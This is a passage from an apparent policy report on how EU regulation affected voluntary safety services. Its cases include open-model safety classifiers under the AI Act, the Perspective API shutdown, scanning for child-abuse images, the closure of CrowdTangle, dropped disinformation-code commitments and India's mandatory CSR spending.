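The AI Act treats open models more leniently than closed ones. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give information about the models to companies that build on them. Open-source providers are exempt from both duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk (The Next Web, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Act separately exempts open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules for uses such as chatbots and deepfakes.

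Most safety classifiers probably don't need the exemption for open models in Article 53. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a filter that sorts messages into 14 categories hardly fits that definition. A regulator could argue that Llama Guard 4 is still a language model underneath, with 12 billion parameters. Meta would then have trouble claiming the exemption, which requires a licence that lets people freely use, modify and share the model. Llama's licence makes companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask for permission. Its exclusion of Europeans weakens Meta's claim further, and *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, an Open Source Initiative forum thread, cites the exclusion as another reason to reject the open-source label.

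OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also under Apache 2.0, would have a much better claim to the exemption. The Act adds little cost for small filters like these, so it gives developers little reason to withdraw them. The exemption matters more for large models, because a developer whose model carries systemic risk can't avoid the duties by publishing it.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API is a service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sends it a comment and gets back scores for qualities such as toxicity, insult, threat and profanity, which moderators can use to decide what to review first. It is free, covers 18 languages and has more than 1,000 partners, according to the trade directory entry *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*.

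Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective API. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access or higher limits in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind and because its own mission is changing.

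The first reason is plausible, because general language models can now do much of the same work. Discourse, which makes forum software, used to offer Perspective to its customers and now directs them to a feature that moderates posts with a language model of their choice. In the company's support thread, *Discourse Google Perspective API*, staff say the newer feature can do everything Perspective did and adapt to each community. But one forum owner said he had found a Gemini model inadequate for his community and had no other toxicity tool. Staff told him to try a newer version.

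Commercial firms also want Perspective's users. Moderation API's *Perspective API alternative* advertises more than 120 languages, with a free tier and paid plans. Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* offers a free replacement that runs on OpenAI's technology. These are sales pages, but they show that websites will have alternatives. The company behind a free replacement could still withdraw it, as Google did with Perspective.

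Researchers will find Perspective harder to replace than websites will, because a website can use any filter that works, but a researcher comparing comments from 2020 and 2027 needs to score both sets with the same one. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats Perspective as measurement infrastructure for studying online language and evaluating language models. Google runs Perspective on its own servers, so nobody outside the company can keep a copy. People who have downloaded Llama Guard, however, would still have it if Meta stopped offering it.

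Regulation probably played no part in the closure. Jigsaw's notice does not mention any law, and the service is ending everywhere at once, including in countries with no relevant duty. A company worried about European rules could have closed the service only in Europe, much as Meta did with its models. The closest evidence of a regulatory cause comes from Moderation API, which claims that Perspective processed data only in the United States and advertises its own European storage as an advantage. If true, this shows at most that some European customers had a reason to prefer a competitor. The closure counts as coincidence in the terms used for the other cases, because better general models would have reduced demand for Perspective without any new law.

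### New tools since 2025

Developers have meanwhile released more free safety tools. Google published ShieldGemma 2, a classifier for harmful images, in March 2025. In October, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard and Anthropic released Petri, a program that tests models for bad behaviour in simulated conversations. AISI's software for running model evaluations, Inspect, has been open source since 2024.

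Other organisations have added filters. NVIDIA (2025) put a safety classifier on Hugging Face in August 2025, the month the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began, and lists it for use worldwide. NVIDIA built it on a text-only Llama model, so Meta's European exclusion does not apply. Another new filter, *AMALIAGuard-4B*, is for European Portuguese. Six of its 12 categories concern risks under the GDPR that its developers say existing filters do not explicitly cover, so privacy law gave them a reason to build a safety tool.

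This count could miss some withdrawals, because companies announce the tools they release but rarely those they withhold. Still, if the AI Act were driving free tools out of Europe, at least some of these developers would probably have excluded European users, and only Meta is known to have done so.

Law can therefore explain only one of the two withdrawals, and only in part. The GDPR probably led Meta to exclude European companies in 2024, but Meta's own choices have kept the exclusion in place since. Those companies lost an image filter and a small improvement in text filtering. The GDPR was also not a new safety duty on AI developers. It had applied since 2018, and Meta's difficulty was with using personal data for training.

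## Scanning for child abuse images in Europe

European privacy law interrupted another voluntary safety service almost four years before Meta restricted Llama Guard, and the law's role is much clearer in the earlier case. On 21 December 2020 a change in EU communications law put the scanning of private messages for child sexual abuse images in legal doubt. Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and several other companies continued. EU-related reports of suspected abuse fell by about 58% over the next 18 weeks. When the legal basis lapsed again in April 2026, Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would keep scanning too, and reports to the German police fell by about a quarter.

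### How companies find known images

Some email and messaging companies check the pictures and videos that users send for known child abuse material. They report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit. Its CyberTipline has taken reports from the public and online companies since 1998 and helps police act on them, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Companies sent 21.4 million of the 21.7 million reports it received in 2020, according to NCMEC's *Rise in Online Enticement and Other Trends* (2021).

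The main technique is *hash matching*:

1. A child protection organisation verifies that an image shows abuse. Software turns the image into a hash, a digital signature from which nobody can reconstruct the picture.
2. The organisation adds the hash to a database that companies can use.
3. When a user sends an image, the company's software computes its hash in the same way and looks for a match in the database.
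4. If there is a match, the company reports the image, and NCMEC makes the report available to police in the country concerned.

Hash matching finds only images that someone has already verified. To find new images, or adults who approach children for sex, companies use classifiers that detect suspicious patterns, much as Llama Guard does with harmful text. Classifier results need more human review because they are guesses about material nobody has checked.

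### The change in the law

The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law from 2002, protects the confidentiality of communications. Until late 2020 it covered traditional telephone services but not messaging apps, webmail or internet calls. A company that scanned messages on those newer services had to comply with the GDPR, but not with the directive's stricter rules.

In 2018 EU lawmakers passed the European Electronic Communications Code, which, from 21 December 2020, widened the definition of a communications service. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) explains that this brought messaging and webmail under the ePrivacy Directive. The directive contained no specific rule on scanning for child abuse. Member states could make their own exceptions to fight crime, but not all had.

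NCMEC called the effect on scanning unintended. Lawmakers had two years to prevent it. A committee of the European Parliament approved a temporary exemption on 7 December 2020, but negotiations between the EU institutions ended for the year without agreement.

### Why Facebook stopped and others continued

NCMEC (2022) collected statements from the time in which Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and the social app Yubo publicly committed to continue scanning. Snap made the same promise a day after the law changed. Facebook stopped, and in July 2021 a participant in a child protection webinar was still asking about the effect of "Facebook's shutdown of reporting in the EU" (Safe Online, *12th SO Global Knowledge Exchange Webinar Recap July 2021*, 2021).

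All of these companies faced the same directive, but it did not give them a clear answer. An industry statement of 21 December said several overlapping laws had created "significant ambiguity". EU countries were still writing the change into national law, and the Commission was preparing new rules on child abuse material. The statement concluded that the responsible course was to keep the safety commitments that users relied on. A more cautious company could conclude from the same ambiguity that it should stop until lawmakers had settled the matter.

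The companies also had different amounts to lose. The change in the law added liability to the cost of scanning in the first section's inequality, and the size of that liability depended on how likely a regulator was to act and how much damage it could do. Private messaging was central to the business of Facebook, which already had a poor reputation on privacy. LinkedIn and Roblox were less obvious targets. This probably explains part of the difference in their responses, but Google and Microsoft also ran large email services and accepted the risk.

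### What the 58% measures

NCMEC found that EU-related reports from technology companies fell by 46% in the first three weeks after 21 December, by 51% in the first six and by 58% in the first 18. According to the campaign group Fight the New Drug, the 46% figure compares the three weeks before the change with the three weeks after it. NCMEC describes the baseline for the 58% figure only as the weeks before the change.

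A baseline of a few weeks is short, and the first weeks after the change included Christmas and New Year. But a holiday lull would have ended in January, and the fall was larger by late April. The annual figures also point to a cause specific to Europe:

| | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports worldwide | 21,751,085 | 29,397,681 | +35% |
| Reports made available to EU countries | 1,046,350 | 555,831 | −47% |
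| EU share of all reports | 4.81% | 1.89% | −61% |

If the EU had kept its 2020 share, it would have received about 1.4 million reports in 2021, some 860,000 more than it did. The rest of the world is an imperfect comparison, since reporting can grow faster in one region than in another. NCMEC warned that other factors might have affected the numbers, and it was campaigning for an exemption when it published them. Still, EU reports began to fall sharply when the law changed, while reports rose elsewhere, and this is strong evidence that the law was the main cause.

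If the companies that stopped scanning account for the whole fall in reports, they previously supplied more than half of the EU's total. Facebook is the only large company known to have stopped. A safety service can therefore shrink by half even when most of its providers continue.

The 58% drop in reports does not measure a change in the amount of abuse. A company that stops looking for abuse images is likely to make fewer reports, whether abuse rises, falls or stays the same. NCMEC says that a high number of reports can reflect a platform's many users or its thorough searches. Totals also depend on how incidents are grouped into reports. Reports worldwide fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report says about child safety* notes that the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, because some reports combined several.

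The figure also doesn't show how many of the lost reports would have helped the police. A Swiss police spokesperson said that just under 10% of about 9,000 reports received in a year were criminally relevant. NCMEC disputed this. Its analysts reviewed the images and videos in the 2020 reports to Switzerland and estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic abuse material. The two percentages measure slightly different things, because the Swiss one covers all reports and NCMEC used its own definition of abuse material.

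### The temporary exemption

The EU adopted Regulation 2021/1232 on 14 July 2021. It suspended the relevant confidentiality rules for companies that scanned messages for child sexual abuse, if they met certain conditions and complied with the GDPR, but it did not require companies to scan.

Reporting does not seem to have recovered as soon as the exemption arrived. If EU reports had stayed 58% below their old level until the end of July and then returned to normal, the total for 2021 would have been about 34% lower than in 2020, but it fell by 47%. Companies may have needed time to restart their systems or meet the conditions. AISI, by contrast, seems to have resumed testing new models within weeks.

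The exemption was meant to last three years, to give lawmakers time to agree on a permanent law. The Commission proposed one in May 2022, but negotiations dragged on, and in 2024 the EU extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed another extension, to April 2028.

This time Parliament wanted tighter limits. On 11 March 2026 it voted 458 to 103 to extend the exemption only to August 2027 and to leave out encrypted messages, according to mobilenet.cz's *Evropský parlament prodloužil výjimku pro Chat Control* (2026). Negotiators from Parliament and the member states then failed to agree. Lupa.cz's *Jednání o Chat Control 1.0 neuspěla* reports that Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of Parliament who opposes mass scanning, expected companies to have to stop scanning immediately. Parliament rejected an extension later that month, and the exemption expired on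 3 April.

### The second lapse

Before the exemption expired, DOT Europe's *Open letter on extension of ePrivacy derogation* (2026), from an association of online companies, also warned that a lapse would interrupt detection and reporting. But on the day the exemption ended, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services. In Google's *Reaffirming commitment to child safety*, the companies said of the lapse only that it "clouds the legal certainty" of their work. Snap's *Reaffirming Our Commitment to Child Safety* (2026) lists hash matching among the methods the companies had been using.

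Google, Microsoft and Snap had made the same choice in 2020, but Meta had changed its mind. The legal case for continuing was hardly stronger than before. According to the Council's text, companies can no longer rely on the GDPR alone, and having scanned before the law changed does not justify scanning now. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) supports scanning, but it too interpreted the expiry to mean that companies could no longer do it.

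One difference was the Digital Services Act, an EU law on illegal content that did not yet exist in 2020. *‘Irresponsible failure’*, a Guardian report carried by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, described companies as banned from scanning but liable for failing to remove illegal content. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported that the companies were relying on the act, or on their own terms of service, as a legal basis.

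Meta could also expect less trouble from regulators if it kept scanning. It was acting with three other large companies, and the Commission, which had itself proposed to keep scanning legal, was unlikely to punish them. Lupa.cz's *Konec plošného skenování konverzací?* reports that Commission spokespeople repeatedly declined to say whether the companies were breaking the law. National regulators could still act, however, and Gregorová filed complaints with two Czech authorities.

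Germany provides the best public count of what happened next. In June, netzpolitik.org published official police figures in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, rounded here to the nearest hundred:

| Month in 2026 | Reports from NCMEC | Criminally relevant reports |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20,800 | 11,000 |
| February | 21,500 | 14,400 |
| March | 19,000 | 12,100 |
| April | 15,600 | 9,600 |
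| May | 14,400 | 7,800 |

Reports in April and May averaged 27% less than in the first three months of the year. Criminally relevant reports fell slightly more, by about 30%, so the decline was not mostly in irrelevant reports. However, the decline started in March, before the exemption expired. The federal police said that monthly numbers often fluctuate widely and that they could not yet link the decline to the expiry.

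The fall in Germany was about half as large as the one NCMEC measured in 2020 and 2021, which is consistent with Meta's decision to keep scanning. But the comparison is rough, since the German figures cover one country and two months. Smaller companies may have stopped scanning without announcing it, which could explain some of the decline.

The figures do not prove that the exemption was unnecessary, although Netzpolitik.org concluded from the continuing reports that they did. Four of the largest companies said they would continue despite the legal doubt, so we cannot infer from the figures what would happen if those companies decided to obey the stricter reading of the law. A service is also easy to lose if it depends on companies' willingness to risk a lawsuit.

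Supporters of scanning exaggerated in the other direction. The European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, claimed in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that the lapse meant up to 55,000 missed reports a day. That would be about 20 million a year, roughly what NCMEC received worldwide in 2024. Germany, the EU's most populous country, received about 600 a day in 2025.

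### The return of the exemption

When Parliament voted again on 9 July, members voted 314 to 276 to reject the new exemption, but the rejection failed because at that stage it required a majority of all members, including those who were absent. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that members then excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, from the exemption. The member states accepted this change on 23 July, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). The exemption now runs until 3 April 2028.

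The new exemption again permits scanning without requiring it. Companies must use the least intrusive technology available and consult a privacy regulator about it. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it. Companies that were already using a technology have eight months to complete the consultation, as long as they start it within one month. A company that scanned through the lapse can therefore continue during the consultation, but the text leaves open whether its scanning during the lapse was lawful.

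### Privacy and the missing data

Opponents object that the companies search everyone's messages, although almost all of their users are not suspected of any crime. Euronews (2025) reported that Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, called the practice "warrantless, error-prone mass surveillance". Gregorová argues that fighting crime is a job for police supervised by courts, and that private messages should be searched only if a judge authorises it for a particular suspect.

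Better software could reduce the errors but would not answer Gregorová's point, because even a perfect filter has to examine innocent people's messages to identify the guilty. The Council acknowledges in its text that voluntary scanning interferes with all users' privacy. It also notes that abused children need confidential ways to talk to a trusted adult or a lawyer.

The objection is stronger for some scanning methods than for others. Hash matching only checks whether a picture is on a list of known images, and the company learns nothing about pictures that are not on it. A grooming classifier is more intrusive because it has to analyse conversations. Supporters of scanning tend to cite the detection of known images, while critics tend to attack the broader methods.

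Weighing the benefits of scanning against the intrusion requires good data on both, which the companies did not supply. In its review of the first exemption, available on EU Monitor, the Commission found that companies' reports "varied substantially" in the kinds and volumes of data they covered. For example, Google listed data about potential victims among the information it sent to NCMEC, while LinkedIn, Microsoft and X did not.

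LinkedIn reported scanning 21 million images from the EU in 2022. That number shows the scale of the intrusion, but not how many images were abusive or how many the software wrongly flagged. Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms at that volume. At a hypothetical rate of one in 10,000, the software would wrongly flag about 2,100 images a year.

The 2026 exemption is meant to fill this gap. Companies must report on a standard form the number of cases they find, their error rates and the outcome of users' complaints. Member states must publish how many children they identified and how many offenders they convicted. These figures could show whether scanning leads to rescues and prosecutions, which NCMEC's count of reports cannot do.

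### A conflict between duties

Facebook's suspension of scanning is the clearest case so far of a law causing a company to withdraw a voluntary safety service. The ePrivacy Directive imposed a privacy duty that appeared to forbid scanning. It set no minimum for finding abuse, so the case does not show that companies given a legal minimum will do no more than it requires. An exemption can protect a service from such a conflict, but a temporary exemption has to be renewed, and European lawmakers missed the deadline.

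The permanent law could be a better test of whether a safety duty displaces voluntary work. Negotiations were resuming in Brussels when the IWF launched a campaign for a strong version. The member states want to keep scanning voluntary, but the negotiators could still make it compulsory for some services. Companies would then have a legal minimum, and researchers could see whether they kept looking for abuse where the law did not require it.

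## Platform research tools and disinformation commitments under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, covers work that platforms were already doing voluntarily, so it tests crowding out more directly than the privacy law that stopped Facebook's scanning. In August 2024, about a year after the Act began to require access to public platform data, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders track public posts. The replacement excludes most journalists. In January 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok dropped almost a third of their commitments under a voluntary code on disinformation, a few months before the code gained legal weight. The Act probably caused many of them to drop commitments when they did. Its role in CrowdTangle's closure is less certain, because Meta had been scaling the tool back for years.

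### What CrowdTangle did

CrowdTangle counted the likes, comments, shares and other reactions that public posts on Facebook and Instagram received. Fact-checkers could use it to see which false stories were spreading and which pages spread them. Researchers could also download and keep the data. *Followers do not dictate the virality of news outlets on social media* (2024) uses downloaded tables that list, in order, every post in the history of news outlets' Facebook pages.

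Journalists, fact-checkers and researchers relied on CrowdTangle for more than a decade. Meta spent years cutting the tool's funding, disbanding teams and restricting users, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* (2026). Bloomberg reported in June 2022, four months before the EU adopted the Act, that Meta had pulled support for the tool.

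In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle on 14 August. More than 100 watchdog groups and others signed a petition in protest. Institutions asked Meta to wait until early 2025 because so many countries were holding elections in 2024. In April the European Commission also criticised the timing, as heise's *Final end* reports. Meta still closed CrowdTangle on 14 August.

Meta said on CrowdTangle's help page that its data products were "evolving alongside technology and regulatory changes". Closing the tool would free resources for the Meta Content Library, which the company had designed partly to meet new legal requirements. Rebekah Tromble, who runs an institute on data and democracy at George Washington University, thought the library could become powerful but was not yet. Scire (2024) quotes her as saying that Meta had often made big promises to researchers and then backtracked.

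### How the Content Library compares

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Researchers, journalists and fact-checkers | People at universities and non-profit research organisations |
| Facebook coverage | Pages, groups and verified profiles | Pages, groups, events, and profiles that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers |
| Downloads | A page's entire history | Posts from pages with at least 15,000 followers or likes, and profiles with at least 25,000 |

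The Meta Content Library covers somewhat more of Facebook than CrowdTangle did. But applicants must belong to a non-profit organisation that has research as a primary purpose or core activity, according to the rule quoted in The Washington Times (2024). This excludes most newspapers and broadcasters, because they are commercial. Before CrowdTangle closed, the Columbia Journalism Review published a joint investigation which found that the library had fewer features than CrowdTangle on eleven key topics, and that getting access was slow.

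The download limits in the table come from *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which draws on interviews with researchers about getting data from platforms. The limits affect small countries most. A politician's page with 10,000 followers may matter a great deal in Estonia, but a researcher could not download its posts. One European interviewee thought Meta had set the thresholds with the United States in mind. Some interviewees felt platforms were doing only enough to satisfy regulators.

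Approved researchers do much of their work in a "clean room", a secure environment that keeps the data on controlled machines. This protects users' privacy but makes the library's data hard to combine with other sources. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes how this affected a Canadian research group that monitors news and politics across several platforms. The group had collected Facebook data since early 2022 but lost access the day CrowdTangle closed, because the clean room was incompatible with its system and it could not build an alternative in time. For Instagram, the group switched to scraping (automated copying from web pages), which it considers less reliable.

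Researchers may also be unable to tell what is missing from the platforms' research tools. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) recorded what artificial accounts saw on Meta and TikTok platforms, then searched for the same material through the companies' research tools. It could not determine how much each restriction removed, because several restrictions overlapped and the companies did not explain why a particular post was unavailable. Both companies have since changed their definitions of public data several times, so the gaps may now be different.

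### What Article 40 requires

Since 2023, Article 40(12) of the Act has required the largest platforms to give researchers access to data that is already public on their sites, in real time where technically possible. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and use it to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Under Article 40(4), they can also apply through national regulators for data that is not public. The detailed rules for such requests took effect on 29 October 2025.

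These duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. About 25 platforms and search engines qualify, and the Commission recently added ChatGPT as a search engine, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). CrowdTangle helped inspire the public-data rule, which some people called "the Crowdtangle provision", according to CAAD's *Meta sunsets Crowdtangle*.

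But the Act's rule covers only researchers without commercial interests, while CrowdTangle, the service that inspired it, also served commercial newsrooms. Meta could therefore drop most journalists and still claim to have met its new duty.

### The cases against X and Meta

The Commission's first enforcement action under Article 40 was against X. Under Elon Musk, the company had dismantled Twitter's free data programme and steered rejected applicants towards paid access, which cost at least $5,000 a month. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's evidence. For five months after the duty began, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees worked on applications, all part-time.

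On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The decision was the first to find a company in breach of the Act. The Commission also rejected X's claims that applicants had to be in the EU or belong to an institution to get public data.

X's first plan to fix the problem was inadequate. On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted a revised plan, which gives eligible researchers free data access and lets them scrape public data without breaching X's terms. *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* (Pala, 2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. X's appeal against the decision could still undo these gains. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) suggests that X may have offered the remedies mainly to avoid daily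 penalties.

The case against Meta has moved more slowly. The Commission opened it on 30 April 2024, after Meta had announced CrowdTangle's closure but before the tool closed, partly to investigate whether outsiders had an effective way to monitor elections in real time. On 24 October 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access. According to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the Commission found that the companies' procedures were burdensome and often produced partial or unreliable data. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine each company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

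According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its data tools since the Act took effect, while TikTok argues that looser safeguards for researchers could conflict with the GDPR.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission made some of Meta's promises legally binding. These cover how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. The Commission was still investigating the lack of an election-monitoring tool, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). A Commission spokesperson told reporters that platforms had not offered commitments in the other areas that were strong enough to make binding. No fine or final decision against Meta over researcher access is known.

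### Did the legal right replace CrowdTangle?

The Content Library replaces part of CrowdTangle for academics who pass the vetting and study large accounts, but almost none of it for commercial newsrooms. By early December 2026, newsrooms had gone nearly 28 months without an official substitute, with no sign of one coming. Researchers can now also apply for non-public data, which CrowdTangle never offered, so some may eventually be better off. But applying through a regulator is of little use to someone tracking a rumour in the week of an election.

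Private tools have filled some of the gap. One, Arbiter, uses AI to collect and analyse posts from several platforms. Its users include the broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the Filipino news site Rappler, and people from more than 100 organisations have registered. But Arbiter gets some of its data from platforms' own interfaces and from scraping companies, so platforms can still make that data harder to collect.

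Meta links CrowdTangle's closure to regulation. The Act probably influenced the design of the replacement, but it explains the closure itself less well. Meta had been cutting support for CrowdTangle before the duty existed, although the Commission had proposed the Act in December 2020 and Meta could have been preparing for it. Meta also closed the tool worldwide, including in countries with no such law. X cut free access too, and it plainly was not trying to comply with Article 40. A tool that helps journalists find embarrassing material brings a platform little commercial benefit, which alone may have been enough reason for Meta to close it.

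However, the Act gave Meta a convenient occasion to close CrowdTangle. Closing it in an election year would have been harder to defend if Meta had had no new tool to point to.

### The disinformation code becomes part of the law

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement, and a stronger version followed in 2022. It contains 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures on subjects such as fact-checking, political advertising and data for researchers. Companies choose which measures to accept.

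On 13 February 2025 the European Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Act, effective 1 July. According to the Commission, independent auditors now check every year whether companies keep their commitments, and the code serves as a benchmark for whether the largest platforms have done enough about systemic risks. A company may still refuse a measure, but it must then show that its alternative works at least as well, according to *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* by Democracy Reporting International (DRI). DRI is a Berlin-based campaign and research group that has itself signed the code.

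Conversion therefore gave companies the same incentive as developers in California to promise less. They could act on it by revising their lists of measures before the conversion. The Commission published the new lists on 22 January 2025.

### Counting the dropped commitments

DRI compared the measures that 11 services had accepted in 2022 with those on the new lists. Four commitments had no separate measures, so it counted each of them as one, which made 132 in all. It then added up the measures that each service had accepted. Combining its figures by company gives:

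| Company | Services counted | 2022 | 2025 | Change | Fact-checking measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing Search, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% | Dropped all |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | Kept 8 of 11, on condition that similar services do the same |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% | Dropped all |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% | Kept most, but under review |
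| Total | 11 services | 845 | 581 | −31% | |

DRI's slide deck, *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025), gives slightly different totals, 855 and 586, but the same 31% fall. It reports that measures on fact-checking fell by 64%, on political advertising by 55% and on support for researchers by 52%.

The count measures promises and weights them equally, so a promise to pay fact-checkers counts as much as a promise to attend meetings of the code's task force. A company with several services can also lose the same measure several times. Some dropped measures had little left to apply to. Google and TikTok gave up all of theirs on political advertising because they did not allow such ads or were about to stop allowing them. Even without the political advertising measures, the deck's totals fall by 28%.

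All the platforms that had promised to help fund and set up an independent body to vet researchers dropped that promise. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-backed research network, had already started preparing such a body. National regulators now vet researchers who want non-public data, which may partly replace what the platforms had promised. The law does not require platforms to fund an independent body too.

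### Why the companies cut their promises

Some of the evidence directly links companies' withdrawals to the code's conversion into a DSA Code of Conduct. On 16 January 2025 Axios published details of a letter in which Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told the Commission that fact-checking "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services". Brussels Signal's *Google rejects EU demands for fact-checking* (2025) quotes him as saying that Google would leave all the fact-checking commitments "before it becomes a DSA Code of Conduct". LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped measures on media literacy and safe design, and complained that these terms were too vague.

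DRI thinks fear of audits is a weak excuse, because the code is often more specific than the Act and therefore easier to audit. That is true, but the code's specificity also makes a broken promise easier to prove.

LinkedIn's other reason is less convincing. It said fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, but its own 2024 risk assessment had rated election misinformation as a high risk and listed work with external fact-checkers among the company's safeguards.

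Cost may have contributed, since many fact-checking organisations depend on money from platforms, but it does not by itself explain why several companies cut their commitments in the same month. Commercial strategy explains Google's position better. Axios reports that Google had never made fact-checking part of its content moderation. The conversion would have forced it to either start or risk a bad audit, so it withdrew the commitment.

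The timing makes the effect of politics harder to separate from that of the law. On 7 January Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's American fact-checking programme, and Donald Trump returned to office two days before the Commission published the lists. Technology executives were courting Trump, and some had urged him to resist European enforcement, according to AllSides' *Google rejects EU fact-checking commitments for Search and YouTube* (2025). But if politics had been the main cause, Meta would probably have made the deepest cuts. It made the smallest, and Microsoft, which had made no comparable announcement, made the deepest.

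X had left the code altogether in 2023. The Commission reacted strongly, but by January 2025 it had not fined X for anything under the Act, so the other companies could see that leaving had few immediate consequences. TikTok's condition, which freed it to drop its fact-checking promises if Meta did, also shows that companies were watching one another.

Meta cut its measures by 9% for WhatsApp and Messenger, which were in principle outside the Act's scope when the lists came out, and by about 15% for Facebook and Instagram, which the Act does cover. This fits the view that legal exposure encouraged the cuts, but the comparison is rough because Meta had accepted far fewer measures for the messaging apps and cut only six in total from them.

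The conversion best explains the timing, and the companies' dislike of particular measures probably determined which ones they dropped. It seems to have crowded out promises more than actual work, since companies had not been keeping many of their promises. Nine academics who examined the first reports under the 2022 code found that 55% of the answers to qualitative questions were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) says that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years before formally abandoning them.

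Audits have not clearly helped fact-checkers. *Accountability in name only* (2026), a survey of experts in 21 EU countries, found that fact-checkers still had a marginal role and little idea how their work affected platforms' decisions. Google and Microsoft also no longer promise to fund fact-checking organisations, which leaves those organisations with less to rely on if a platform decides to end its funding.

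The code could still produce useful information. DRI notes that companies' reports under the code had been the only source of figures on how many researchers applied for public data and how many each platform rejected.

### The end of political advertising and its archives

Another European law, a regulation on the transparency of political advertising, led Google and Meta to stop running political ads in the EU. The regulation applied from 10 October 2025. Google had announced its withdrawal in November 2024, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both blamed operational difficulties and legal uncertainty under the new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google restricts EU political ads to official communications only*. Google had argued that the law defined political advertising so broadly that it could not reliably identify the ads at scale, although it must still identify them to enforce its own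 ban.

The public also lost access to records of past campaigns. On 28 September 2025, Liz Carolan, who writes an Irish newsletter on technology and politics, noticed that Google's public archive no longer showed political ads from any EU country. Seven years of data had become inaccessible, according to 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries*. Google had said in its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) that old election ads would stay public, "subject to retention policies". It kept political ads for up to seven years but other ads for only 365 days, so it may have begun treating the old election ads as ordinary ones.

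Meta's archive is shrinking because Meta deletes political ads after seven years. In *The disappearing ad library*, Who Targets Me expected Meta to delete the first European ones in April 2026. On that schedule, Meta will delete the last in October 2032.

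## Mandatory minimums: India's social spending law and car crash tests

Since April 2014, section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013 has directed larger firms to spend 2% of their profits on social causes. These firms could not opt out, whereas platforms could drop their promises under Europe's disinformation code before it gained legal weight. Firms that had been spending less than 2% raised their spending on average, while those that had been spending more cut back by about 30% compared with other generous firms that the law did not cover. After a 1994 crash-test rule in the United States, some American car makers improved only what the test measured, while others went well beyond it.

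### What section 135 requires

The law applies to any company with at least 5 billion rupees in net worth, 10 billion in sales, or 50 million in net profit (about $770,000 in the law's early years). The profit threshold usually determines whether a company is covered. A covered company must set up a board committee on corporate social responsibility (CSR), publish a policy, and spend at least 2% of its average profit over the previous three years. It may choose from a long list of causes, including education, health and the environment. Spending that is part of its ordinary business or benefits its own employees does not count.

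At first a company could spend less than the required 2% if it explained why. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) found that only about a third of 53 large companies spent the full amount in the first year. Nearly all the others gave explanations, often weak ones, such as that the rule was new or that good causes were hard to find in time. A company that gave no explanation risked a fine of 10,000 rupees, about $150, plus 1,000 rupees a day.

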